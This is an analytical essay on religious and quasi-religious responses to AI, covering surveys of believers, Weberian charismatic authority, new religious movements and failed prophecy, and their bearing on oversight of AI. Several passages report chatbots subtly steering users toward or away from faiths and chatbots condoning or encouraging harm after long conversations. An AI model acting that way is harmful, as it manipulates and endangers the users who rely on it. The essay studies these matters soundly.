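# Religious and quasi-religious responses to advanced AI and their effects on oversight

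## Religious responses to AI and what oversight means

Religious responses to artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways people bring faith, or something like it, to the technology. Some believers distrust AI on religious grounds. Others ask a chatbot to explain scripture or help them pray, and a few people revere AI itself or expect it to bring about the end of the world. These responses matter for AI governance because they may affect how readily people accept AI's answers and how much control over AI companies they want. Most research covers only part of this relationship. For example, a survey may show that religious people are more willing than others to consult a chatbot without measuring whether they act on its answers or which laws they would support.

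Believers may worry about AI and still trust it with their spiritual lives. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), by Barna, a US firm that polls on religion, draws on an online survey of 1,514 US adults in November 2025. In that survey, 48% of practicing Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, and 83% worried about it misinterpreting scripture. Only 17% did not report that worry, so at least 31% both trusted AI and worried about it. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors, only 12% said they would trust AI with spiritual growth.

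The conflict looks less common under a stricter count. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* combines two questions about AI's benefits into one score and two about its harms into another. Nineteen percent of practicing Christians scored high on both, compared with 7% of Americans with no faith, so strong ambivalence seems to be a minority position even among practicing Christians. Both results concern stated attitudes, and "would trust" is hypothetical.

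Interviews help explain how one person can hold both views. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), a small study of prototype prayer tools, found that some participants liked having an assistant outside their social circle. One expected to tell it things she found hard to share with other people. But this appeal depended on the assistant being impartial, and many participants doubted that AI could be impartial enough.

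### Four responses

People whose wariness of AI comes from an established faith base their objections on that faith's teaching. Hindu participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) became more concerned when AI systems went beyond depicting religious figures and simulated a divine presence or voice. They worried about inaccuracy, but also that a convincing voice could give spiritual authority to invented content. One participant held that a divine encounter has meaning because a person has cultivated it spiritually. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, told Anis, for *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (2026), that AI may help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

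Other believers use AI as a tool for existing religious practices. In 2024 a church in Lucerne, Switzerland, placed an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional booth for two months to answer visitors' questions. *Is AI a Religion?* (Harrison-Clarke, 2025) reports mixed reviews, with some visitors hearing little beyond religious clichés. Ordinary chatbots answer far more religious questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted about 70 million enquiries about religion a week in the year to September 2026, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. Roughly 22 million of them concerned the meaning of religious texts. OpenAI concluded that people use AI to deepen their faith and not to replace it, but a count of questions cannot establish this, and some of the questions may come from people curious about a religion they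 do not follow.

Some people revere AI itself. The clearest example is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship a superintelligent AI. Devotion can also be much vaguer. Sea of Faith Network's *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* distinguishes explicit belief systems about a coming superintelligence from "implicit religiosity", in which people absorb the idea of a godlike AI from the images companies use to sell AI.

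Apocalyptic interpretations give AI a role in the end of the world or of the present order. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats a remark that the journalist Karen Hao reported from an OpenAI researcher, about developers who believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human being, would literally cause "a rapture". In some Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. The remark is one person's description of colleagues, so it is weak evidence of what they believed, but it illustrates that a person with an apocalyptic view may look forward to the end rather than fear it.

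A single product can provoke more than one of these responses. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) describes GitaGPT, which its founder calls an "AI spiritual companion". It uses AI avatars of the god Krishna to give personal guidance drawn from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Its users may see this as ordinary religious practice with a new tool, while a Hindu who objects to simulated divine voices would see it as a clear example of the problem.

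### Why scholars disagree over what counts as religion

Whether devotion to AI counts as religious depends on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* divides definitions into substantive and functional ones. Substantive definitions require belief in a distinctive kind of reality, as in the anthropologist Edward Tylor's 1871 proposal that religion is "belief in spiritual beings". Functional definitions look at the role that practices play in people's lives. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as whatever system of practices unites people into a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich defined it as whatever dominant concern organizes a person's values.

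Some beliefs and practices count as religion under one of these definitions but not another. Marxism and nationalism can count as religions under a functional definition, although neither requires belief in a god or spirit. A villager who wears an amulet against malevolent spirits is religious by Tylor's definition, but Durkheim would call the practice magic.

The same split runs through writing about AI. In *AI and Religion*, Prohl (2026), a scholar of religion at Heidelberg University, argues that AI has already become a religion, although most users would not describe it that way. Prohl defines religion as a cultural practice that uses material forms and repeated actions to make assumptions that cannot be empirically verified seem plausible. In Prohl's account, technology leaders first describe AI as a superhuman force. Chatbots' quick, personal answers then make AI seem omniscient to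 people who use them every day, and having a phone always in their pocket makes it seem omnipresent. This definition is broad, however. Heidelberg University's *Formations analogous to Religion* lists marketing, romantic love and consumerism beside AI as parallels to religion, so readers can learn little about AI in particular from its place on the list.

Harrison-Clarke does not believe that AI is a religion, but worries about how easily it takes on religion's authority. Shipley takes a middle position. AI has no creed or congregation, but no single checklist covers every new religious movement (scholars' neutral term for a recently founded religious group). Shipley would rather study what people do with AI, including whether they grant it something like charismatic authority, the sociologist Max Weber's term for authority based on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts. All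 three writers are concerned with authority, so their dispute over the word "religion" matters less than it first appears.

The choice of definition can still distort research. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion* warns that some definitions threaten to determine a study's conclusions in advance. AI religion already has millions of followers if every habitual chatbot user counts as practicing a religion, but very few if religion requires worship and an organized community. Any estimate of how AI religion affects oversight would change accordingly.

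A quasi-religious response to AI has features of religion, such as devotion, revelation or prophecy, but arises outside any established faith. The term leaves open whether the response is a religion. Arthur Greil developed the concept of quasi-religion for groups and activities that deal with the sacred but do not fit what Americans ordinarily mean by religion. Robbins's *Quasi-Religions* gives examples including Alcoholics Anonymous and holistic health groups, and adds that many such groups would probably qualify as religions under standard sociological definitions. "Quasi" therefore marks a poor fit with the everyday meaning of "religion", without implying fraud or madness.

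Some people nonetheless find such labels insulting. In 2024, an audience member at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in the United Kingdom, asked whether AI would lead to "fake religions". Singler, an anthropologist, questioned the word "fake", since anthropologists train themselves not to judge the beliefs they study (Singler and Eiviler, 2025, *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*). The same restraint should apply to warnings about AI. A forecast of catastrophe may sound like prophecy and still rest on good arguments, and only examining those arguments can show whether it does.

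### Two levels of oversight

Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to check, correct, restrict or stop AI systems and their developers. It operates at two levels.

At the personal level, oversight means checking an AI system's answer before relying on it. A Christian who asks a chatbot about a difficult passage might read the surrounding chapter, consult a commentary or ask a pastor. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, similarly advises pastors to keep teaching people how to engage with scripture and to keep building relationships, because people can rely on these when AI gives them an incomplete, misleading or wrong answer.

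Individual users can miss religious bias in a chatbot's answers even when they read carefully. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, reports research suggesting that chatbots can steer users toward or away from religious perspectives even when the answers sound objective. Someone who asks about grief and gets an answer that leaves out religion cannot tell from that one answer whether the omission was a reasonable choice for that question or part of a pattern across thousands of conversations.

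At the institutional level, laws, regulators and outside evaluators constrain the companies that build AI. Legislators can prohibit a use of AI, and a regulator with the necessary powers can demand documents or impose penalties. Outside evaluators can look for patterns that no single user would see. A consortium of universities did this in 2026 with three studies of how AI models handle questions of faith. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the studies found that models systematically sidelined religious perspectives and subtly steered people who asked about conversion toward some faiths and away from others. Such evaluators can publish their findings, but without legal powers they cannot make a company change its product.

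Personal deference to AI and institutional oversight of it can vary independently. A person may accept whatever a chatbot says about forgiveness and also vote for strict regulation of the company that made it. Religious language might also weaken institutional oversight even if no one defers to a machine. An introduction to a forum on The Immanent Frame argues that the story of a coming "robot God" dominates discussion of AI's risks and diverts it from subjects such as the consolidation of corporate power. Testing this claim would require evidence about what people stop discussing when they discuss superintelligence.

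### Deference, opposition and support for oversight

Deference means letting an AI's output, or its supposed knowledge, settle a question one could have judged oneself, so asking an AI for advice is not in itself deference. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) found that Americans who were more religious sought moral advice from chatbots more often, but they explicitly do not claim that people follow the advice they seek. Deference could in principle extend well beyond personal advice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that an ideology urging humanity to let AI set humanity's goals will gain traction.

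Opposition is rejection of AI, or of some use of it. Support for oversight is approval of a particular check, such as a safety test, a licensing law or a ban. Opposition should not be treated as a measure of support, as the case of an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com illustrates. Zheng and colleagues recount that the chatbot lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. The critics got a change without any new law, and their anger is not evidence of what law they would have wanted. One critic might favor a legal ban on AI clergy, while another might think that the state has no business deciding who or what may act as a priest.

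The reverse combination also occurs. An essay in The Conversation welcomes AI worship as a new source of meaning and calls for regulation to stop companies from deliberately exploiting worshippers. But it opposes requiring companies to restrict their chatbots to prevent such religions from emerging.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public and AI researchers about AI systems that might have experiences. Among the public, more religious respondents tended to be more supportive of regulating and banning such systems, while more right-wing respondents tended to be less supportive of regulation. Religious conservatives therefore belong to two groups that lean in opposite directions on regulation. Among the AI researchers, more religious respondents tended to agree more that governments should encourage the development of these systems. The relationship between religiosity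 and views on oversight seems to differ between populations.

### What different kinds of study can show

In two studies with 695 US participants in total, Zheng and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also tended to seek moral advice from a chatbot more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, which means the two measures shared about a tenth of their variation. Religious practice may lead people to consult chatbots, but some people may be inclined to seek guidance wherever they can find it. The researchers state that their data cannot establish a cause.

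The researchers had preregistered both studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to search the data for a striking result and then present it as the original prediction, but a preregistered survey is still weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to different conditions. They might ask half to write about God and the other half to write about an ordinary day, then compare how often each group accepts an AI's recommendation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in upbringing, politics and everything else, so a difference too large to be a fluke is evidence that the writing task caused it. If the researchers also preregistered the experiment, readers can check that they planned this comparison in advance. Even then, the result concerns only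 a brief reminder of God and a particular task. A lifetime of religious practice could have a different effect, and accepting a recommendation in a laboratory is very different from opposing a law.

Reports of individual cases can establish that something is possible and suggest how it happens. A writer in Asia Times found numerous cases in which chatbots had condoned or encouraged harm to users or others after long and intense conversations. The writer also notes that there are no official statistics on how many people turn to chatbots for companionship, advice and spiritual guidance. Without that number, nobody can work out from the cases how often such conversations go wrong. Journalists are also more likely to hear about dramatic cases than uneventful ones, and a person's difficulties may have begun before the conversations did.

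In 2020 Singler published an analysis of social media posts that used the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", sorting them into seven types. Some users were pleased with a music recommendation, some were drivers grateful for a good day's work, and others were writing parody. The study shows that people use religious words when an opaque system affects their lives. Singler and Eiviler acknowledge that there were relatively few posts. The wording alone also cannot show whether a driver who felt "blessed" believed that anything had blessed them, or would have objected to a regulator inspecting the algorithm.

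## What theories of charismatic authority and new religions predict

Sociological theories about devotion to prophets and gurus suggest how an AI's devotees might react when it makes a mistake, or when a company changes or withdraws it. The evidence for these theories comes from human leaders, so applying it to AI takes some argument. It also concerns how devotion begins and ends, which makes it more relevant to deference than to support for oversight.

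### Three kinds of authority

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of part of Weber's posthumous *Economy and Society* (1922), defines authority more narrowly than everyday speech does. People have authority when a group will probably obey their commands and accepts their right to give them. To obey is to act on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. Someone who persuades people through skill in discussion has influence over them but not authority.

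People may accept a command as legitimate on legal, traditional or charismatic grounds. Under legal authority, they obey properly enacted rules, and obey officials only within the powers of their office. For example, a tax inspector can demand a company's accounts but has no authority over whom its owner marries. Under traditional authority, people obey someone whose position rests on long-standing custom, such as a hereditary chief. Custom also limits what the chief may demand. Parsons (1947), in the introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, explains that new rules in such a system have to pass as old ones that have fallen into disuse.

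Weber argued that charismatic authority depends on followers' belief in the leader. A sign, originally a miracle, persuades them that the leader has superhuman or at least exceptional powers. They come to see recognizing the leader as a duty, so they blame anyone who ignores the leader rather than treating that person as merely unconvinced. The leader has to keep supplying proof. If success stays away for long, and above all if followers stop benefiting, the authority will probably disappear. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and sometimes had to abdicate, because these disasters suggested that the emperor lacked the required gift.

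Charismatic authority is hard to oversee because no rules bind the leader. A citizen can appeal against an official who exceeds the powers of the office, and a villager can remind a chief of custom. A charismatic leader's followers have neither option, so the main check is that they may stop believing in the leader.

Charismatic authority in its pure form does not last. It turns into traditional authority, legal authority or a mixture of the two, a process Weber called "routinization." This happens because followers want their community to continue and the leader's closest helpers want secure positions and incomes. These interests become obvious when the leader dies or disappears and the group needs a successor. The group may search for someone with particular marks, as in the choice of a new Dalai Lama, or accept an heir the leader named. People may also come to believe that charisma passes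 through a family or through a ritual such as anointing. Charisma conferred by ritual belongs to the office, so a priest's blessing counts even if the priest is personally unimpressive.

### Whether an AI can hold charismatic authority

Weber's definition of charismatic authority does not require leaders to have the gifts their followers see in them. He included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. By the same reasoning, an AI would not need consciousness or sincerity to hold charismatic authority. Its users can credit it with extraordinary knowledge, and they see new results from it every day.

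Other parts of Weber's account fit AI badly. He was writing about individual personalities, whose followers often admire their heroism or exemplary lives. An AI has no life story and has sacrificed nothing for its message, but Weber also allowed for trust in a leader's revelations, which a chatbot can produce on request. He also wrote that charismatic leaders of the pure type despise regular income, whereas companies sell access to chatbots by monthly subscription. He conceded that this contempt was often more an ideal than a fact, though, and devotees can distinguish the AI from the company that charges for it.

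The requirement of obedience is a more serious obstacle. People mostly ask chatbots for answers and accept those answers because they expect them to be right. That can be deference, but in Weber's terms it is closer to influence than to authority. Under charismatic authority, a user would follow an instruction that seemed unwise simply because it came from the AI, and would think others wrong to refuse.

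A company can also change its chatbot's manner and opinions with a software update. This could add to the chatbot's mystique rather than destroy it, because devotees can blame the company for whatever disappoints them. Followers of a prophet whose powers fail have to wonder whether the prophet ever had them, but devotees of a chatbot that gives foolish answers after an update can say that the real AI is still there behind the company's restrictions.

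### A human who speaks for the AI

The theory applies more easily when a human claims to speak for an AI. Charismatic groups have long taken instructions from oracles, and Weber mentions a tradition that an old war oracle chose Saul as king of Israel. A human spokesperson has a life story and can make sacrifices. They can also decide which of the AI's outputs count as messages, explain away the bad ones, and lead the group to a new model when the old one disappears. The few churches built around AI had human founders.

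*Charisma and Authority in New Religious Movements*, a review that draws on several disciplines, emphasizes that followers help create and maintain the myth around a leader. It also discusses the leader's inner circle, or "charismatic aristocracy". The first people to interpret an AI's messages for others could form such a circle.

Anyone with an account can check a chatbot spokesperson's claims by asking the same model the same question, and may get a different answer. An ancient oracle's priests could avoid this problem. Weber argued that when two people both claim charismatic authority, only some kind of contest can settle the dispute, since in principle only one of them can be right. A spokesperson therefore has good reason to claim private access to the AI or a special gift for interpreting it.

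People who revere an AI itself call for a different kind of oversight than people who revere a person who speaks for it. A regulator can affect what an AI tells its followers by imposing requirements on the company that runs it, but a change to the model may leave a human spokesperson's authority intact.

### Why people join and why most leave

Research on new religious movements gives some idea of who might become an AI devotee. *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization* (Dawson, 2009), a report for Canada's defense research agency, reviews this work. The movements of the 1960s and 1970s mostly drew young people from middle- and upper-class families, with above-average education and fairly secular upbringings, although scholars had at first assumed that new religions attracted poor and desperate people. Some researchers then proposed that recruits felt deprived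 even if they were not. Dawson objects that this could explain almost any action, and that it does not distinguish the few who join from the many who feel the same way but do not join.

Personal relationships explain more about why people convert. Leading studies of conversion, among which Dawson cites a 1965 paper by the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, found that social networks, emotional ties and intensive contact with members turn potential converts into actual ones. Converts tend to have fewer and weaker ties to other people, so they have less to lose by joining an unconventional group, though complete loners are unlikely to convert. About half show signs of having already searched for religious answers, for example by reading, attending lectures or briefly joining other new religions.

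These findings give some reason to doubt that chatbots will bring many people into organized movements. In the late 1990s, Dawson and Hennebry studied how new religions used the internet and found little evidence that people were joining because of it. Winning converts still took a great deal of face-to-face contact. Unlike a 1990s website, though, a chatbot can talk with someone for hours every night and may seem affectionate. This provides intensive contact and perhaps an emotional tie, but not a circle of friends. We can't tell from the older studies whether that is enough to win converts.

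Dawson reports that only a small fraction of people exposed to recruitment by new religious movements ever join, and that more than 90% of those who join leave voluntarily in less than two years. He cites Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), and the psychiatrist Saul Levine's *Radical Departures* (1984). Both found that joiners tended to come from stable families and were struggling to form an identity separate from their parents. A year or two in a movement may have been long enough for them to do so. Members who leave commonly begin to doubt the group's doctrines only after important relationships have collapsed.

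These figures are hard to reconcile with the theory that "cults" brainwash their recruits. If a group had techniques that could overpower a person's will, most people who attended its recruitment events would join, and few could leave. According to Dawson, most scholars of new religions agree that brainwashing does not exist. They think new religions influence their members in essentially the same ways as established religions, armies and therapists do. He accepts that exploitation sometimes occurs and that the pressure on members varies. High turnover is also weak evidence about the pressure on the minority who stay.

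The same caution should apply to claims that chatbots brainwash people. If devotion to AI follows the older pattern, most of it will fade without intervention. A researcher who interviews only current devotees would then overestimate how long devotion lasts.

### What happens when prophecy fails

For decades, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was the most influential evidence on how believers react when events prove them wrong. The book is about Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The three psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

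No saucers came. Early on December 21 Martin announced a new message, saying the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Her followers had turned away most reporters before the deadline, but now they contacted the press themselves. The psychologists took this as confirmation of their prediction that deeply committed believers who had one another's support would keep their belief after events refuted it, and would reassure themselves by trying harder to convert others. In 1957 Festinger published a general theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the evidence.

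Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this. He drew partly on the psychologists' notes, from a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The notes and other sources show that the group was seeking converts well before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, had sent the prediction to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none published it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. In their private notes, Festinger and Schachter described the group's approach to some teenage visitors before the deadline as "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids."

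The psychologists also influenced the events they were studying. Martin regarded Riecken as spiritually exalted, and Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. When he returned and declared that his doubts were gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the world's reprieve. Kelly points out that the book's best example of believers rescuing a failed prophecy followed directly from a researcher's performance.

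The group soon dissolved. In 1955 a UFO magazine quoted Martin as saying she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She attracted new followers under another name, but Kelly found that none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends or even describes the prediction.

Kelly's case against the book is strong because much of the evidence comes from what the researchers wrote at the time. Other studies also did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described. Kelly cites one study of a Baha'i group that became smaller and less enthusiastic after a failed prediction, and two of Jehovah's Witnesses whose efforts to win converts suffered.

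Whether Martin's followers kept their faith depends on which belief is meant. Kelly counts only belief in her specific prophecy, since her followers already moved in circles where belief in UFOs and psychic messages was common. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prophecy failed. Both can be right, because the leading believers seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the worldview that had made it plausible. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

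A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sees an irony in Kelly's findings because the psychologists responded to the failure of their own prediction by campaigning vigorously for their theory. This would illustrate the theory only if they still sincerely believed it, and Kelly says the historical record does not show whether they did.

Scholars disagree about how often religious movements survive a failed prophecy. Influential reviews by J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and by Dawson in 1999 concluded that many do. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones, and that some of the supposed survivors had already collapsed. Of Melton's five examples, two groups disintegrated immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Jehovah's Witnesses, however, have outlasted several failed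 predictions. Routinization may explain this, since members of an established organization can stay loyal to its offices and habits when a prophecy fails.

### How a threatened leader can turn to violence

A few new religions have ended in mass violence. Walliss describes in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence* how more than 900 members of Peoples Temple, a Californian movement led by Jim Jones, died at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978. In 1995 the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Dawson (2009) observes in *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements* that the popular media tend to blame such events on "manipulative and mad" leaders.

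In his report on radicalization, Dawson identifies three conditions that the violent groups shared: strong apocalyptic beliefs, an unusually strong emotional investment in a charismatic leader, and growing physical and symbolic barriers between members and the rest of society. Outside pressure often triggers the violence.

Charismatic leaders can lose their legitimacy more easily than other leaders, though charismatic leadership is not dangerous in itself. Dawson lists four tasks they must manage: maintaining their persona, keeping followers from identifying with them too intensely, handling the shift toward rules and offices, and achieving new successes. These tasks can conflict. For example, a leader who delegates daily business may stabilize the group but lose personal control of it. In the groups that became violent, leaders mismanaged these tasks and provoked a crisis of legitimacy.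 The crisis made members more desperate about the group's stagnation or instability, and the group became more extreme fairly quickly.

This account explains past violence better than it predicts future violence. Dawson calls the three conditions necessary but not sufficient and acknowledges that almost all new religions have them to some degree. He finds it difficult to say how much of any of them is too much. Researchers developed the theory mainly by comparing groups that had already turned violent, so it cannot give the odds that a similar group will become violent.

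Dawson's theory applies most directly to AI movements with a human spokesperson, who can lose followers and status when the AI disappoints the group. If a regulator orders a model offline, the spokesperson could present the order as persecution and urge the group to act before it is too late. The theory would not explain any harm that a lone chatbot user suffers or causes, because such a user does not belong to the kind of closed group that Dawson studied.

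### Predictions about AI devotees

Researchers could test these theories by following the same devotees before and after a model errs, changes or disappears. They would need to start early, because much of the dispute over Martin's group is about how actively it sought converts before the prophecy failed. The theories suggest six predictions.

1. Devotees will explain away an isolated mistake, but most will leave after a long run of failures that affect their own lives. Devotion that survived years of useless or harmful advice would count against Weber's account.

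2. When an AI's definite prophecy fails, most devotees will soon abandon the prophecy but continue to believe that AI is special. Some will transfer their devotion to another model. A lasting rise in recruitment above its earlier level would support Festinger and his colleagues against Kelly.

3. When a company changes a revered model's personality, devotees will object even if the new version is more accurate. People who use the model only for practical help will mostly welcome the improvement. Since a user may also miss a familiar manner without revering it, researchers would have to ask whether people think the company had any right to make the change.

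4. When a company withdraws a model, most of its devotees will drift away within two years. Those who remain will tend to have friends in a group of believers or a spokesperson who can name a successor to the model. Protest alone would be weak evidence of devotion, because users have protested over withdrawn models for many reasons.

5. Organized violence will be very rare. Where it occurs, it will come from closed groups with apocalyptic beliefs and a human leader whose position is under threat. An attack by an open, loosely connected group would count against Dawson's account.

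6. Devotees' views on oversight will depend on what it does to the model they revere. They will oppose an order to correct it or shut it down, but many would support a law that forbids its maker to alter or withdraw it. A survey that asked only about stricter rules for AI companies could count these people as supporters of oversight, even though the law they want would make a faulty model harder to correct.

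## Surveys of religiosity and attitudes to AI

Billions of people belong to established faiths and few revere AI, so the attitudes of ordinary believers could matter far more for AI policy than those of AI's devotees. Most surveys on the subject ask how worried or hopeful people are about AI. The answers provide some evidence about whether religion leads people to oppose AI, but little about whether it leads them to defer to AI, and almost none about which forms of oversight believers want.

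Worry about AI is common among the general public. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). A poll in which most churchgoers worry about AI is therefore weak evidence that religion makes people wary, since most people who don't go to church may worry too. Researchers have to ask more and less religious people the same question and compare their answers.

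### Anxiety and threat in Chile and the United States

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys of religiosity and attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the second measured how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. In both surveys, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI.

The Chilean result is the better guide to a whole population because a representative sample includes people with little or no religion. Everyone in the American survey was religious, so it could compare more devout people with less devout ones but could not show whether American believers are warier than atheists. The surveys also measured different reactions, and a person can judge that AI threatens society without feeling anxious about it.

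The researchers used the American survey to explore why religious people might be wary of AI. They examined three possible mediators, meaning variables through which religiosity may influence attitudes.

One was moral progressivism, roughly a preference for progressive over traditional positions on moral questions. Devout people tend to be less progressive, and they may distrust AI because they associate it with technology companies whose values they reject. In that case, their wariness would come more from their social identity than from religious teaching about machines.

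Another was the belief that God created humans in his image. This teaching, from Genesis, sets humans apart from the rest of creation. People who hold it might be wary of AI because a machine that can hold a conversation can seem to blur that distinction. But they could also believe that God gave humans a share of his creativity and that building AI is a good use of it.

The last was aversion to playing God, an objection to people interfering with nature or taking on powers that belong to God. It concerns what developers do, whatever the resulting machine is like. Someone with this objection might want certain research to stop, while someone who worries mainly about human uniqueness might be satisfied with a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines.

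To test a mediator, researchers estimate two relationships and multiply them. Suppose each extra point of religiosity goes with half a point more aversion to playing God and, among equally religious people, each extra point of aversion goes with 0.4 points more perceived threat. Each extra point of religiosity could then be adding 0.2 points of perceived threat through aversion. This calculation assumes that aversion precedes the sense of threat. In a survey that measures everything at once, the order could be the reverse, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to agree that its makers are playing God. *God or the Machine?* therefore concludes only that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may shape the relationship.

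Other evidence suggests that the objection to playing God applies to AI more than to science in general. In a supplementary study reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023), 498 religious people rated AI, robotics and four scientific fields. They associated AI and robotics with playing God more than they did any of the four fields, by a gap ranging from about 0.4 points for medicine to about 1 point for mathematics on a seven-point scale. They also considered AI and robotics less compatible with religion than any of the four fields.

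### The size of the difference

Religiosity seems to explain only a small part of why people differ over AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their religiosity and their concern about eight possible developments, such as robot caregivers and faked recordings in an election. Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern, so the model predicts a gap of about half a point between the least and most religious people who are otherwise alike.

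The same survey found no detectable relationship between religiosity and opposition to the further development of AI. More religious people were also no more likely to think that the risks outweigh the benefits. The questions were probably sensitive enough to pick up opposition, since women were more concerned than men and clearly less supportive of development. Religious Americans in 2024 seem to have worried slightly more about particular uses of AI without wanting its development to stop. They may still favor limits on some kinds of AI, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found for systems that might have experiences.

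The half-point gap could be an underestimate. Palm and colleagues compared people with equal trust in science and similar views on how cautious innovators should be. If religion makes some people trust science less, and that distrust makes them more worried about AI, holding trust constant removes part of religion's influence from the estimate.

International surveys also find a weak relationship in the same direction. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots* (Webster and Ivanov, 2024) analyzed a global survey of 1,263 people about robots in service industries. More religious people were more likely to be "robophobic" than "robophilic", but the effect of religiosity was not particularly strong, and other attitudes mattered more. These results may not carry over to AI in general, because a person who dislikes the idea of a robot waiter may be happy to use a chatbot.

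Jackson and colleagues also reanalyzed a Pew survey of 32,330 people in 20 countries and territories from 2019 and 2020. People who considered religion more important in their lives were less likely to call AI and robots good for society, but the correlation was only −0.08, which means the two measures shared less than 1% of their variation. In a 2017 US survey, the correlation between attending services and enthusiasm about machines doing most human work was −0.09. The samples are large enough that even correlations this small are unlikely to be due to chance, but they would help little in predicting a particular believer's views. Both surveys took place before most people first talked to an AI, through ChatGPT.

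### Worry alongside trust and hope

Religious people can be both more worried about AI and more willing to rely on it. In *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, Kozak and Fel (2024) surveyed 1,088 students in Poland and 1,010 in the United Kingdom. The students rated their willingness to entrust AI with six roles, including childcare, financial transactions and medical care without physicians. Students who regularly practiced a religion had an average total score of 14.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 11.7 for those who did not practice.

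This is the closest these surveys come to measuring deference, because handing over childcare or medical decisions means letting AI replace a person's judgment. However, the choice was hypothetical. Both averages also fell below the scale's midpoint of 18, so even the practicing students tended to be reluctant. Religious practice accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

Religiosity still predicted trust in AI after Kozak and Fel adjusted for nationality, gender and year of study. But some of the difference could come from international students. Students who were neither Polish nor British had the highest trust of any nationality group, averaging 15.9. They came from many countries, but the adjustment treated them as one group. If those from more religious countries also trusted AI more for reasons unrelated to religion, the adjustment would not account for it.

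In an earlier article about a Polish sample of the same size, the same researchers examined students' emotions. Religious students reported more fear and anger about AI than other students, but less sadness and disgust. The groups did not differ detectably in curiosity, joy or trust. Only the later study found a difference in trust, possibly because its questions covered specific tasks, whereas the earlier study measured trust with a single item. Fel and Kozak (2025), however, found that Christians had moderate emotions about AI that were slightly more positive than negative, while nonbelievers had the most varied and intense ones.

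Barna found a similar mixture among American adults in November 2025. Sixty-six percent of practicing Christians thought AI was improving their lives, 13 percentage points above the national figure, but 57% called AI a threat, the same as the national average. This combination helps explain why 19% of practicing Christians scored high on both opportunity and risk, compared with 10% of non-practicing Christians.

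Some of this apparent ambivalence may come from a tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, which would lead people to endorse both "AI is making the world a better place" and "AI is a threat". If this tendency is stronger among practicing Christians than among others, they will look more ambivalent than they are. It cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because it should also have pushed their agreement that AI is a threat above the national average. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and so has an interest in how Christians view AI.

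Protestant pastors were more worried about AI than practicing Christians in general. In Barna's separate survey of pastors, 72% called AI a threat and 79% thought it biased, compared with 57% and 54% of practicing Christians. Anyone who judges a church's opinion of AI by what its clergy say may overestimate how alarmed its members are.

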